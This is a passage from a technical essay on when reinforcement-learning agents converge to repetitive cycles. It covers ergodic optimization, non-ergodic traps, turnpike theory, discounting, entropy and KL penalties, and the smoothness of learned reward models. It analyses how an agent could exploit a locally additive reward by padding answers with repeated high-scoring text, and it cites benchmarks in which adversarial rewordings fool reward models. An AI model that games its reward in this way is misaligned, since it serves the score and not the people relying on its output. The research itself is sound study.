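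A related problem shows that an agent free to choose its actions may have no periodic optimum when the state space is infinite. Suppose an agent repeatedly picks a matrix from a finite set and multiplies the product so far by it, aiming for the fastest long-run growth. Jeffrey Lagarias and Yang Wang conjectured that, for every such set, some repeating sequence of choices attains the fastest growth. Huang and colleagues recount that Thierry Bousch and Jean Mairesse refuted this, but that the weaker conjecture that it holds for typical sets of matrices remains open, so a periodic optimum may still usually exist.

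When an agent runs on a computer in a deterministic environment, the state space is finite and the theorem on simple cycles applies, so the open conjecture matters less. A proof of the conjecture would add a reason to expect the same cycle to persist as the environment is described in finer detail.

### Random environments

Real environments also contain chance. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* that fixing the agent's policy leaves a Markov chain, in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. Even a very simple policy can produce a trajectory that never repeats.

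Suppose a fair coin decides at each step which of two bins fills up, and a robot earns 1.1 points for emptying the left bin when it is full and 1 point for the right. The best policy is to go to the full bin, which earns 1.05 points per step on average. This policy is simple in the sense that it has a short description. But the robot's sequence of bins is as random as the coin flips, with an entropy of one bit per step, so the trajectory isn't simple in any of the four senses.

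The theorems on cycles don't contradict this, because M(f) is the best average over all orbits, including those with the luckiest chance events. We could include the coin in the system by letting the doubling map supply the flips, one digit at a time. The best orbit would then be a cycle, as the theorems suggest, on which the left bin fills every time and the average is 1.1. But the robot can't choose the flips, and for almost every sequence of flips it averages 1.05. The theorems therefore support the argument only when the agent controls the chaos, as the digit-writing agent does. They don't show that an agent will settle into a cycle when the chaos comes from weather, customers or a noisy motor.

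The agent doesn't need to add randomness, because in a finite environment some deterministic policy attains the best average reward. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that this is still true when the transition probabilities are uncertain and each policy is judged by its worst-case average reward. When the agent follows such a policy, the variety in its trajectory comes from the environment.

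Small amounts of chance may make little visible difference. Baumann and colleagues point out that one action that sometimes leaves the state unchanged is typically enough to break periodicity in the technical sense. But if a robot on a four-step loop fails to move 1% of the time, it still completes about 96% of its laps without interruption and would look repetitive to anyone watching. How much chance weakens the conclusion depends on whether the best action varies with the random events, as it does with the bins.

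A changing environment can also prevent a permanent loop. Baumann and colleagues give the example of several agents learning at the same time, where each agent's environment shifts as the others change their policies. T is then no longer fixed, so the best cycle may later become a poor one.

### Steps that cannot be undone

*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) distinguishes two uses of the term "non-ergodic". In a non-ergodic *environment*, the starting state can have a lasting influence on where the agent ends up. With non-ergodic *rewards*, the average over many runs differs from the average along one run.

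Traps and one-way steps make an environment non-ergodic. Suppose a robot starts on the second floor of a building and can go down stairs but not up. One staircase leads to the east wing of the first floor and another to the west wing, and the wings are not connected.

| Region | Average reward on its best cycle | One-off reward for taking the stairs there |
|---|---|---|
| Third floor | 9 | cannot reach it |
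| Second floor | 2 | starts there |
| First floor, east wing | 6 | 0 |
| First floor, west wing | 4 | 10 |

M(f) is 9, but the robot can never reach the third floor. From its starting point it can average at most 6 points per step, and if it takes the west stairs it can never again average more than 4. West is still ahead until the fifth step, because after n further steps the robot has earned about 10 + 4n points in the west wing, compared with 6n in the east.

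Karp's method needs only a small change. We split the graph into regions where every state can reach every other, find the best cycle in each, and compare only the regions that the agent can still reach. Contreras's theorem doesn't require a connected state space, so it still holds, but the best cycle for a typical reward may be on the third floor.

In an environment with one-way steps, training does not necessarily lead the agent to the behaviour with the highest long-run average reward. Repetition is no less likely, since the best behaviour within each region of a finite deterministic environment is still a simple cycle. One-way steps can even make repetition more likely, because an agent in a trap with a single state stays there under every reward. But they also make the outcome harder to predict from the reward model alone. Two copies of the robot with the same reward could end up in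 different loops because of one early choice.

Baumann and colleagues note that this problem doesn't arise, even without full reversibility, if there is a single best policy and the agent can get from every state to the region where that policy operates. For example, if a robot's single best policy operates in the east wing and the robot can always get back there, the number of bad rooms doesn't matter.

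Chance makes traps more deceptive. In an example by Baumann and colleagues, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery, less one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, but it crosses a crowded area, and on 1% of trips somebody there wrecks the robot for good. The safe route takes 20 steps. For a single trip, the direct route is worth 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points, and the safe route 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route will almost certainly be destroyed eventually. Its expected total over its whole life is 8,910 points, which a robot on the safe route passes on its 112th trip. After equal numbers of trips, the safe route is ahead on expected total from the 23rd trip onwards. (If we compare equal times, the direct route stays ahead for about 1,900 steps, because its trips take half as long.)

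In this example, the long-run optimum is to drive the same safe route forever, while the alternative ends with a wrecked robot that never moves again. Both outcomes are repetitive, but the designer presumably wants the safe route.

### When the average run is not the typical one

If half of a large batch of robots take the east stairs and half the west, their long-run averages are 6 and 4 respectively. The average over the batch is 5, but no robot has that long-run average. Baumann and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the delivery robot might work in a small town or a big city, where the risks differ. A policy that maximises the average over both places may not be the best one for either.

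The gap can also arise without a trap. Baumann and colleagues work through the standard example, in which an agent starts with 100 points and bets on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to its stake, and tails takes away 40%. If the agent always stakes everything, its wealth after two rounds is 225, 90, 90 or 36, with equal probability. The mean is 110.25, a gain of 5% per round, but the agent is ahead in only one of the four cases.

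In a long run, about half of the rounds are heads. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, the mean wealth over all possible runs is about 13,150 points, while a run with equal numbers of heads and tails ends with about half a point. A few very lucky runs account for the high mean.

The agent can do better by staking only a fixed share of its wealth.

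| Share staked each round | Growth of the mean, per round | Typical growth along one run, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | +5% | −5.1% |
| One half | +2.5% | 0 |
| One quarter | +1.25% | +0.6% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Mean wealth across runs grows fastest if the agent stakes everything, while wealth in an individual run typically grows fastest if it stakes a quarter. Baumann and colleagues report that agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, learned policies that were less extreme than staking everything but still lost money. Switching to the average-reward objective would not help, because it also averages over runs before averaging over the long term. Training the agent on changes in a transformed version of its wealth did work. For bets that multiply wealth, the natural transformation is the logarithm, which turns the multiplication into addition.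 An algorithm that estimated a suitable transformation from data learned a winning policy.

The premise about what training maximises fails here, because ergodic optimization ranks behaviours by the average along a single orbit, while training ranks them by a mean over many runs. The betting game also lies outside the theorems because wealth has no upper limit, so the state space isn't compact. But these differences don't make the agent's choices more varied. Whether it maximises the mean or the typical growth, its best policy is to stake the same share of its wealth in every round, although the wealth itself never settles into a cycle.

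A reward model that scores the current state on a bounded scale is less exposed to this problem than a betting game. Baumann and colleagues prove that in a finite environment whose rules don't change, the average over time in one run and the average across runs agree in the long run if the policy leads to the same region from every start and does not lock the agent into a strict cycle. They need the condition about cycles because they take the average across runs at a single moment. If a thousand traffic lights all start on green, they turn amber together, so the share that are green at any moment is 1 or 0, while each light is green for a third of the time. Averaging that share over time removes the discrepancy. For rewards of this kind, a lasting gap between the typical run and the mean has to come from separate regions that the agent can't move between, or from an environment that keeps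 changing.

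## Finite horizons, discounting and entropy penalties

M(f) is an average over an endless run, and training rarely maximises exactly that. Episodes end, early rewards often count for more than late ones, and training on human feedback usually includes a penalty for changing the model too much. Each of these can change which behaviour is best.

### A limit on short-run gains

An agent that stops after H steps can ignore what happens afterwards. Under −cos 2πx, for example, it can finish near the peak at 1/2, because the fall to the lowest-scoring state comes after its last step. The Mañé inequality, f + V − V∘T ≤ M(f), limits how much an agent can gain this way. Summing the inequality over H steps shows that the total reward is at most H·M(f) plus the range of V (its largest value minus its smallest).

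For the reward sin 2πx on the doubling map, we can bound the range of V without knowing V. Its Lipschitz constant is at most that of the reward, 2π, and no two points on the circle are more than 1/2 apart, so its range is at most π. The best cycle, 0001, averages about 0.484. No run longer than 31 steps can beat this average by 0.1 per step, because its total gain would exceed π. Over 1,000 steps, no run can average more than about 0.487.

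Very short runs can do much better than the cycle. The best single step earns 1, the best two-step run averages 0.88, and the best three-step run averages 0.74. Under −cos 2πx, the range of V is exactly 2/3, so a run can beat the cycle by 0.1 per step for at most six steps.

The bound gets weaker as the reward gets steeper. On the doubling map the range of V is at most L/2, so for a reward with L = 1,000 the bound allows an advantage of 0.1 per step to last for 5,000 steps. If an episode is shorter than that, the bound doesn't show that the best behaviour within the episode resembles the best cycle.

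### The turnpike property

The same inequality limits how far an optimal run can stray from the points where cos 2πx = −1/2. With c = cos 2πx and reward −c, each step earns 1/2 − (2/3)(c + 1/2)², plus terms that cancel from one step to the next. The best run of H steps earns at least H/2, because the cycle 01 earns exactly that. After the cancellation, the terms left at the two ends of the run add at most 2/3 to the total reward. The penalties (2/3)(c + 1/2)² therefore add up to at most 2/3 over the whole run, so the squares (c + 1/2)² add up to at most 1.

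At any state more than 0.02 away from both 1/3 and 2/3, the square is more than 0.01. An optimal run therefore visits fewer than 100 such states, however long it lasts. All its other states are within 0.02 of the cycle.

Economists call this the *turnpike property*. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, trace the name to Paul Samuelson and co-authors, who compared economic growth to a long drive. If the destination is far enough away, the best route joins the fast road, even if that adds distance at each end. For a short trip, the best route may not use the fast road.

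Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, precisely define the property for discrete-time systems. For every distance ε, the number of steps an optimal run spends further than ε from the turnpike must have an upper bound that does not depend on the starting state or on H. A stronger version requires the distance at step t to be at most C(ρᵗ + ρᴴ⁻ᵗ) for some ρ below 1. This bound is tiny except near the beginning and the end. Both definitions use a single steady state as the turnpike, but Trélat and Zuazua describe problems in which it is a periodic orbit.

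Control theorists call their counterpart to V a storage function. It satisfies an inequality much like the Mañé lemma, with an extra penalty for being away from the turnpike. According to *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023), apart from some technical conditions, this inequality is equivalent to the turnpike property and to the steady state being the best long-run behaviour. Trélat and Zuazua note that the best steady cost corresponds to a quantity Mañé studied in mechanics, but they think nobody has fully exploited the connection.

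#### Opening and closing stretches

Faulwasser and Grüne illustrate the three stages of an optimal run with a fishery. The density of fish, x, changes at the rate x(5 − x − u), where u is the fishing rate, which is at most 5. The reward per unit of time is 2xu − x − 2u. The best steady state has a density of 2.75 and a fishing rate of 2.25, giving a reward of 5.125 per unit of time.

If fish are scarce at the start, the best plan is to wait until their density reaches 2.75, fish at the sustainable rate, and then switch to the maximum rate near the end. At a density of 2.75, fishing at the maximum rate gives a reward of 14.75, nearly three times the sustainable reward, but only briefly, because the fish start to disappear. With a different running reward and a large bonus for the fish left at the end, the best plan also leaves the steady state near the end, but to build up the stock.

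*Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021) has a similar example with money. The optimal plan holds the amount near 2.23 for most of the time and then spends everything.

An agent trained on fixed-length episodes could therefore repeat a loop for most of each episode and do something different in the last few steps. On the doubling map with reward −cos 2πx, the best ending moves the last scored state from 1/3 to about 0.44, which raises its reward from 0.5 to about 0.93. The states just before it have to shift too, which lowers their combined reward, so the total reward for the run rises by only about 0.2.

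#### More than one turnpike

Episode length can also determine which turnpike the agent uses. Trélat and Zuazua give an example with two steady states, one of which is better in the long run but incurs a larger penalty to reach. The optimal path stays near the closer state for horizons up to about 2.3 time units and goes to the better one for longer horizons.

In other systems, where an optimal run settles depends on where it starts. *Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control* (2026) studies problems without the usual assumptions, in which different starting states can lead to different steady states and sometimes no steady state attracts every optimal run. The same dependence on the starting state applies to the robot that can go down stairs but not up.

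A turnpike also doesn't have to keep the whole state fixed. Trélat and Zuazua describe the best plan for a 1,500-metre race, in which the runner keeps an almost constant speed between the start and the finish while position keeps changing. An observer would call this repetitive, even though the complete state never recurs.

### One score at the end of an answer

When a language model gets one score for a complete answer, the steps before the end earn no reward. There is therefore no running average to maximise, and the turnpike argument gives no reason for the middle of the answer to repeat.

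A smooth score can single out any answer. For answers of a fixed length, we can define the distance between two answers as the share of positions at which their words differ. If we score every answer as minus its distance from a particular sonnet of that length, the score has Lipschitz constant 1, and only the sonnet gets the top score of 0.

The sonnet also stays the best answer when the score changes slightly. An answer at distance d from the sonnet scores d points lower. Adding a function with a Lipschitz constant below 1 can reduce that gap by less than d, so the sonnet still scores highest. The same is true of any other target answer. With this distance, there is no counterpart to the theorem that cycles are optimal for an open dense set of smooth rewards.

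The argument for repetition applies again if the score is roughly a sum of local scores. Suppose a reward model in effect gives a point for every reassuring sentence, whatever the rest of the answer contains. The score of a long answer is then a finite-horizon total. The best answer could have an opening that suits the question, a long middle that repeats whichever passage scores highest per word, and a separate ending. Such a score cannot penalise repeating a sentence from three pages earlier, because the penalty would depend on two distant parts of the text together.

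An agent that gets a reward after each of many actions fits the original theory more closely. For language models, much depends on whether the final score reflects the whole answer.

### Discounting

A discounted objective multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. When γ is close to 1, this makes little difference to what the agent can earn. A discounted sum is a weighted combination of finite-horizon totals, so the finite-horizon bound carries over:

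(1 − γ) × (discounted sum) ≤ M(f) + (1 − γ) × (range of V).

For sin 2πx and γ = 0.99, the left-hand side can exceed the best cycle's average by at most about 0.03.

When γ is small, the best behaviour can be very different. Under −cos 2πx, an agent that starts at 1/2 earns 1 and then −1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 1 − γ/(1 − γ). An agent on the cycle 01 earns 1/2 at each step, for a total of (1/2)/(1 − γ). The first total is higher if γ is below 1/4. The first agent still ends up repeating itself, but at the lowest-scoring state on the circle.

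#### How impatience can produce chaos

In other settings, impatience removes the repetition altogether. Economists discovered this in growth models, where the state x is a stock of capital and the agent chooses the next stock, y. The reward u(x, y) is concave, which means that averaging two moves gives a reward at least as high as the average of their rewards.

*On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths* (Boldrin and Montrucchio, 1986) shows how to construct, for any twice-differentiable map, a growth problem whose optimal policy is that map, provided the discount factor is small enough. The map can be chaotic, so the optimal behaviour can be chaotic too.

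A short calculation shows how this is possible. Let h be a map from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself, and define the reward as

u(x, y) = −(K/2)x² + γ(K/2)y² − (1/2)(y − h(x))².

Suppose the best discounted total from any state y is −(K/2)y². Multiplied by γ, this cancels the middle term of the reward. Then y affects only the last term, so the best choice is y = h(x). The total from x is therefore −(K/2)x², as supposed.

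This works for every γ, but the reward is concave only if γ is small enough. For the chaotic map h(x) = 4x(1 − x), we can use K = 8.5 and γ = 0.04, which gives

u(x, y) = −4.25x² + 0.17y² − (1/2)(y − 4x(1 − x))².

This reward is a polynomial, so it is Lipschitz on the unit square and smoother than most functions that the theorems on cycles cover. Yet at γ = 0.04, the best behaviour from almost every starting point never repeats.

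With the same reward, an agent that maximised its long-run average would go to 0 and stay there, earning 0 at each step, while the chaotic policy averages about −1.53. The impatient agent doesn't go to 0 because departing from h can lower its immediate reward by up to half a point, and rewards one step later count for only 4% of their value.

When the reward is concave, standing still gives the best long-run average. Over a long run, the average current state and the average next state are the same number, m, because the next states are the current states shifted by one step. By concavity, the average reward can't exceed u(m, m), which the agent can get by staying at m.

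#### When a cycle of period three can be optimal

Economists have also worked out how impatient an agent must be before its best behaviour can have complicated features such as a cycle of period three. If a continuous map of an interval has such a cycle, it also has cycles of every other period and uncountably many orbits that never settle into a cycle.

Earlier work had found optimal period-three cycles at discount factors of around 0.36, and Gerhard Sorger had proved that there are none above 0.5478. Deng, Khan and Mitra (2020), in *Exact parametric restrictions for 3-cycles in the RSS model*, credit Mitra and, independently, Nishimura and Yano with finding the exact limit in 1996. Period-three cycles can be optimal only if the discount factor is below (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38.

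At 0.38, the effective horizon is about 1.6 steps, compared with 100 steps for γ = 0.99. In these growth models, enough patience rules out cycles of period three, but not complicated behaviour in general. One kind of period-four cycle can be optimal however patient the agent is. Nishimura and Yano also showed in 1995 that optimal behaviour can be chaotic at discount factors arbitrarily close to 1.

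The limit of 0.38 does not apply to reward models in general, because it relies on diminishing returns and on a state that is a single number. For example, the robot earns the most by cycling from hall to kitchen to study, a cycle of period three, even without discounting. But the construction with h does not rely on economic assumptions. If an agent cares only about its next reward, a smooth reward can make it follow almost any rule for choosing its next state.

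### Rewarding entropy

Another way to change the objective is to pay the agent for variety:

average reward + τ × entropy.

The number τ is called the temperature because physicists use the same formula. Jenkinson uses the standard term *equilibrium measure* for a behaviour that maximises this sum. Here we measure entropy with natural logarithms, so a fair coin has an entropy of about 0.69 per flip instead of one bit.

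Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, one worth 1 point and the other worth 0. If it independently chooses the better one with probability p, the objective is

p + τ × ( −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 − p) = e^(1/τ). At a temperature of 0.5 the odds are e², or about 7.4 to 1, so the agent chooses the better option 88% of the time. Its average reward is 0.88 and its entropy is 0.37, so its score, the reward plus 0.5 times the entropy, is about 1.06. Always choosing the better option would score 1, and flipping a fair coin about 0.85.

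| Temperature | Better option chosen | Average gap between worse choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 2.6 steps |
| 1 | 73% | 3.7 steps |
| 0.5 | 88% | 8.4 steps |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | about 22,000 steps |

The worse option always keeps some probability. If that probability is a very small number q, removing the option gains about q points but loses about τ·q·ln(1/q) from the entropy term. Since ln(1/q) grows without limit as q shrinks, the loss exceeds the gain once q is small enough.

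#### Why the best behaviour visits every region

The same thing happens in chaotic systems with a Lipschitz reward. The earlier agent that writes digits is an example. Its state is everything it has written so far, latest digit first, and writing the digit a changes the state from x to (x + a)/2. The best policy chooses between the two new states as in the two-option case, except that the gap in value now includes future rewards and future entropy.

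We can bound that gap. The immediate reward has Lipschitz constant L. The value of the future has Lipschitz constant at most L too, by the same halving of distances that bounds the slope of V. The two possible new states are 1/2 apart on the circle, so their total values differ by at most 2L × 1/2 = L. At every step, each digit therefore has a probability of at least

1 / (1 + e^(L/τ)).

For sin 2πx at a temperature of 1, this is about 0.2%. Every finite block of digits therefore has a positive probability, whatever the agent has written before, so the agent eventually visits every region of the circle. It also never settles into a cycle, because each choice remains random. Similar reasoning applies to other hyperbolic systems in which the agent can reach every region from any other.

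Without the entropy term, no Lipschitz reward can make behaviour of this kind the only optimum on the doubling map, but adding the term makes such behaviour optimal for every Lipschitz reward at every temperature τ above zero. The agent gives up some reward, but if it writes binary digits, its average falls at most 0.69τ below M(f). Jenkinson adds that, in suitable hyperbolic systems, the equilibrium measure has the highest entropy of any behaviour with the same average reward.

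#### How low a temperature is low

Even so, an agent at a low temperature can look thoroughly repetitive. In the two-option case at a temperature of 0.1, it makes the same choice about 22,000 times in a row before switching.

Whether a temperature is low depends on how much more reward per step the best cycle earns than the others. In the earlier example with rewards for pairs of digits, the cycle 01 leads by only 0.01 per step at θ = −0.98. A temperature of 0.1 is small compared with the range of rewards for the four pairs, which runs from −1 to 1. Yet at that temperature the agent follows a 0 with a 1 only about 42% of the time, and its entropy is close to the maximum for sequences without two 1s in a row. To make it alternate nearly all the time, we would have to lower the temperature to about 0.001.

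A smooth reward model often gives several cycles nearly the same average reward, as the fragility of long cycles suggests. A small entropy bonus may then be enough to keep the agent switching between them.

### The KL penalty in training from human feedback

The penalty that Zeng and colleagues describe, for moving away from a default policy, usually takes the form of a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how much more likely the trained model makes its own answers than the default, or *reference*, model would. If π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to an answer y, the divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained model's answers. The objective is

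average score − τ × KL divergence.

The best policy is the reference policy with each answer reweighted according to its score r(y):

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, we can rewrite the objective as τ ln Z minus τ times the KL divergence between the trained policy and this formula. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so the formula gives the unique optimum.

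If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, the divergence is ln 2 minus the entropy, and the problem is the same as the two-option case. With a one-point gap and a temperature of 0.5, the trained model gives the better answer 88% of the time. If the reference model instead gives the better answer 10% of the time, the trained model gives it 45% of the time. The trained model never gives an answer that has zero probability under the reference model.

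When several answers have equal scores, an optimally trained model uses them in the same proportions as the reference model, so their variety is preserved. Variety disappears when differences in score are large compared with the temperature τ. If a polite email scores two points above a curt one, training multiplies its odds relative to the curt one by about 7.4 at τ = 1 and by about 485 million at τ = 0.1.

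The penalty discourages loops only if the reference model makes them unlikely. Suppose that, after each sentence, the reference model has a 1% chance of repeating it. Twenty repetitions in a row then multiply an answer's probability by 10⁻⁴⁰. At a temperature of 0.1, the answer would need about 9.2 extra points of reward to make up for that. If the chance of repeating is 90%, it would need only about 0.2 points.

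We can treat the reference model as a second reward, because the objective equals the average of r(y) + τ ln π_ref(y), plus τ times the entropy of the answers. Even if the score arrives only once, at the end, ln π_ref(y) is a sum with one term for each word, so part of the combined reward accumulates along the answer. That part comes from the reference model, so the smoothness of the reward model doesn't affect it.

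### The low-temperature limit

As the temperature falls towards zero, the entropy term matters less and the agent's average reward approaches M(f). Jenkinson describes the agent's behaviour in this limit, under a mild condition that all systems of symbol sequences satisfy. Any limit of the equilibrium measures, along some sequence of temperatures falling to zero, is a maximizing measure and has the highest entropy of all the maximizing measures.

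If there is only one maximizing measure, the equilibrium measures converge to it as the temperature falls. *On the zero-temperature limit of one-dimensional Gibbs measures* (2007) pointed out that uniqueness is generic for Hölder rewards, before anyone had proved that the generic limit is a cycle. Contreras later proved this for expanding maps. For a typical smooth reward, then, the agent's behaviour approaches a single cycle as the temperature falls, although it still leaves the cycle occasionally at every temperature above zero.

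In the example with pairs of digits, every sequence without two 1s in a row ties for optimal at θ = −1. As the temperature falls, the agent approaches the most random of these behaviours. Jenkinson reports Julien Brémont's theorem that such a limit always exists when the reward depends on only finitely many digits. For rewards on pairs of binary digits, there are seven possible limits.

#### An agent that never makes up its mind

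For Lipschitz rewards that depend on infinitely many digits, the limit may not exist. Chazottes and Hochman (2009) proved this in *On the zero-temperature limit of Gibbs states*, using a reward equal to minus the distance to a carefully chosen set of sequences. Both of its ergodic maximizing measures give an average reward of 0, but more than two-thirds of the digits are 0s under one measure and 1s under the other.

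They build the set in stages from two families of blocks. The first family starts with 00000 and 01000, and the second with 11111 and 10111. At each stage, they form longer blocks from the previous ones. Every new block begins with a long preamble that contains a huge number of combinations of old blocks from both families. After the preamble, the rules differ:

- At odd stages, a new block in the mostly-0 family repeats one old block many times, while a new block in the mostly-1 family can use any sequence of old blocks from its own family.
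- At even stages, the two families swap rules.

The family that can mix its blocks ends up with far more blocks. At a suitable temperature for each stage, the agent writes almost only blocks from that stage. Both families earn nearly the maximum reward, so the difference in entropy leads the agent to use mostly the larger one. It therefore writes mostly 1s at the temperatures for odd stages and mostly 0s at those for even stages, and it keeps switching for ever as the temperature falls.

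No real training run would come near these temperatures. The preamble at the first stage has to contain all 4³³ sequences of 33 starting blocks, so it is at least 7 × 10¹⁹ digits long. The corresponding temperature in the proof is below 2^(−2 × 10²⁰).

*Sensitive dependence of Gibbs measures at low temperatures* (2014) gives a starker example, in which a Lipschitz reward makes the agent alternate between writing almost only 0s and almost only 1s as the temperature falls. Jenkinson describes a related theorem, which says that there is a Lipschitz reward with the following sensitivity. For any sequence of temperatures falling to zero, some arbitrarily small Lipschitz change to that reward makes the agent keep switching between two separate regions along the sequence.

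All these examples need a tie between maximizing measures, which is rare among Lipschitz rewards. A near-tie can have a similar effect at ordinary temperatures. If one loop has a slightly higher average reward and another has many more near-optimal variations, the agent may favour the second at a moderate temperature and the first at a low one. Changing the strength of the KL penalty could then change which repetitive behaviour appears, even if the reward model stays the same.

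## How smooth learned reward models are, and whether training maximises them

The theorems on cycles apply to a trained agent only if its reward is smooth and training pushes the agent toward the highest long-run average reward. Researchers have mostly measured the smoothness of reward models indirectly, and they disagree about what training maximises.

### How steep a network can be

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by some maximum factor. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix, that factor is the matrix's largest singular value, which is quick to estimate. The functions usually applied between these layers add little or no stretch. Multiplying the factors gives an upper bound on L for the whole network (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). Twelve layers that at most double distances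 give a bound of 2¹², or 4,096. Many networks also add each layer's input to its output, which in this example raises each factor from 2 to 3 and the bound to 3¹², or 531,441.

This bound is usually much too high, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. If the directions in different layers were unrelated, L would be smaller than the bound by a factor of about π for each layer after the first, or about 3 billion for 20 layers. The directions in trained networks are related, so we can't just apply this correction. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, and methods that sample slopes near typical inputs can miss the steepest point. So we usually know neither L nor a useful bound on it for a large reward model.

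A network's smoothness can't be inferred from its accuracy either. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained two small image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate but had Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The classifier with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy when they slightly altered the images to fool it.

They also trained language models with 145 million parameters. With a bound of 10, the model predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word) correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. Matching the unconstrained model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. That bound is probably very loose, because the model's largest activation on a test batch was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained one. These were not reward models, but a reward model for text is usually a language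 model that outputs a score instead of predicting the next token.

If a reward on the doubling map had L = 10²⁶⁴, the theorem that a cycle is typically best would still hold, but the smoothness would be of no practical use. The reward could depend noticeably on the next 880 or so digits, and the last section's limit on short-run gains would allow a run to beat the best cycle by 0.1 per step for 5 × 10²⁶⁴ steps.

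### Attention

Language models are built from *attention* layers, which replace each token's vector with a weighted average over the whole text. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs.

The argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. A token at 0 gives every token equal weight, so its output is the average. Moving it slightly away from 0 shifts weight toward the tokens on one side, and the output changes at a rate that grows with the variance of the tokens. For three tokens at −s, 0 and s, in the simplest version of the layer, the slope is (2s² + 1)/3. This is 67 when s is 10 and 6,667 when s is 100, so no single L bounds the slope for every s.

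However, Kim and colleagues point out that the constant is finite if the inputs are bounded. A reward model for text has a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length, so its constant is normally finite. But one of the bounds on the constant that Luo and colleagues review grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, so a text 100 times as long could allow slopes 10 times as steep in each layer. An agent that writes longer and longer answers may therefore move into a region where the reward is steeper than it was on the raters' examples.

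### Smooth in which distance?

L also depends on how we measure the distance between two states. If a robot moves a cup by a centimetre, its joint angles hardly change, but thousands of pixels in its camera image might. The same reward could have a small L as a function of the angles and a large L as a function of the pixels.

For text, we could measure distance by the number of tokens we have to change. "The parcel has arrived" and "The parcel has not arrived" are then one edit apart, but a reward model that rewards truthfulness must score them very differently. A paraphrase might change every token and deserve the same score. An accurate reward model should therefore be steep in this distance and smooth in a distance based on meaning.

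The theorems for symbol sequences use another distance, in which two histories that agree on exactly their latest n symbols are 1/2ⁿ apart. A reward that is Lipschitz in this distance depends mostly on recent symbols, but an attention layer can give a token from 1,000 places back as much weight as the latest one. If a reward model takes off one point for an insult 1,000 tokens ago, its Lipschitz constant in this distance is at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

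The theorems still apply if we choose a distance that decays more slowly, such as 0.99ⁿ, and the insult then requires an L of only about 23,000. But the dynamics now separate histories by only about 1% per step, so the bound on the Mañé correction term V is about 99 times L, or 2.3 million points. That limit on short-run gains is too loose to be useful for a text of a few thousand tokens.

### Reasons to expect smooth rewards

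There is still good reason to expect learned rewards to be smoother than an arbitrary function. In 2019, Nasim Rahaman and colleagues trained networks to fit sums of sine waves and found that the networks learned the slow waves first, even when the fast ones were larger, a tendency known as *spectral bias*. A wave of height A and frequency k has slopes of up to 2πkA, so a network will tend to miss the steepest parts of its target if training stops early, though it may learn them with more training. Rahaman and colleagues also found that fast waves become easier to learn when the data lie on a more convoluted shape in the input space.

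Noise in the labels may also make reward models smoother. Luo and colleagues describe experiments in which noisier labels reduced the bound on L, although random noise in the training updates raised it over time. Human raters often disagree, so their labels are noisy.

Engineers can also enforce smoothness. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each training step, and spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that the layer can't increase the distances between inputs.

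In some kinds of imitation learning, engineers penalise steep rewards directly. A network learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that the network classifies as the expert's. If the network separates the two perfectly, the reward can drop sharply from a high value on the expert's states to a flat, low value everywhere else, where the agent can't use it to work out which way to move. Lionel Blondé and colleagues argued in 2020 that one version of this method works well only with a penalty that limits the reward's slope. The premise that learned rewards are smooth is strongest for rewards like these, because engineers deliberately make them smooth as a function of the agent's state.

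### Scores that change when the meaning does not

If two texts mean the same thing, a reward that is smooth in meaning should give them nearly the same score. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten leading reward models in *reWordBench*. They took pairs of responses in which one was better and altered them in 28 ways that should not change which one is better. Some changes were natural, such as paraphrases and typos. Others were more adversarial, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the better program.

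Accuracy fell for all kinds of reward models, sometimes to below the 50% expected from guessing. In the mathematics problems, the better answer always came in one format and the worse answer in another. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%.

A changed ranking isn't always evidence of a steep reward, though. If two responses score 3.00 and 3.01, a tiny shift in either score can reverse their order. Some changes that hardly affected accuracy still moved the raw scores drastically, which is better evidence of steepness.

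In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave models recordings of robots and asked them to score the robot's progress from 1 to 5. For each of 2,390 recordings, they reworded the robot's goal about nine times, for instance from "pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "after picking radish, place in pink bowl". They counted a contradiction only if the same recording got a 1 or 2 under one wording and a 4 or 5 under another, so only large shifts counted.

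| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action restated as result, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward-8B | 3% | 10% | 11% |
| RoboReward-4B | 3% | 7% | 9% |

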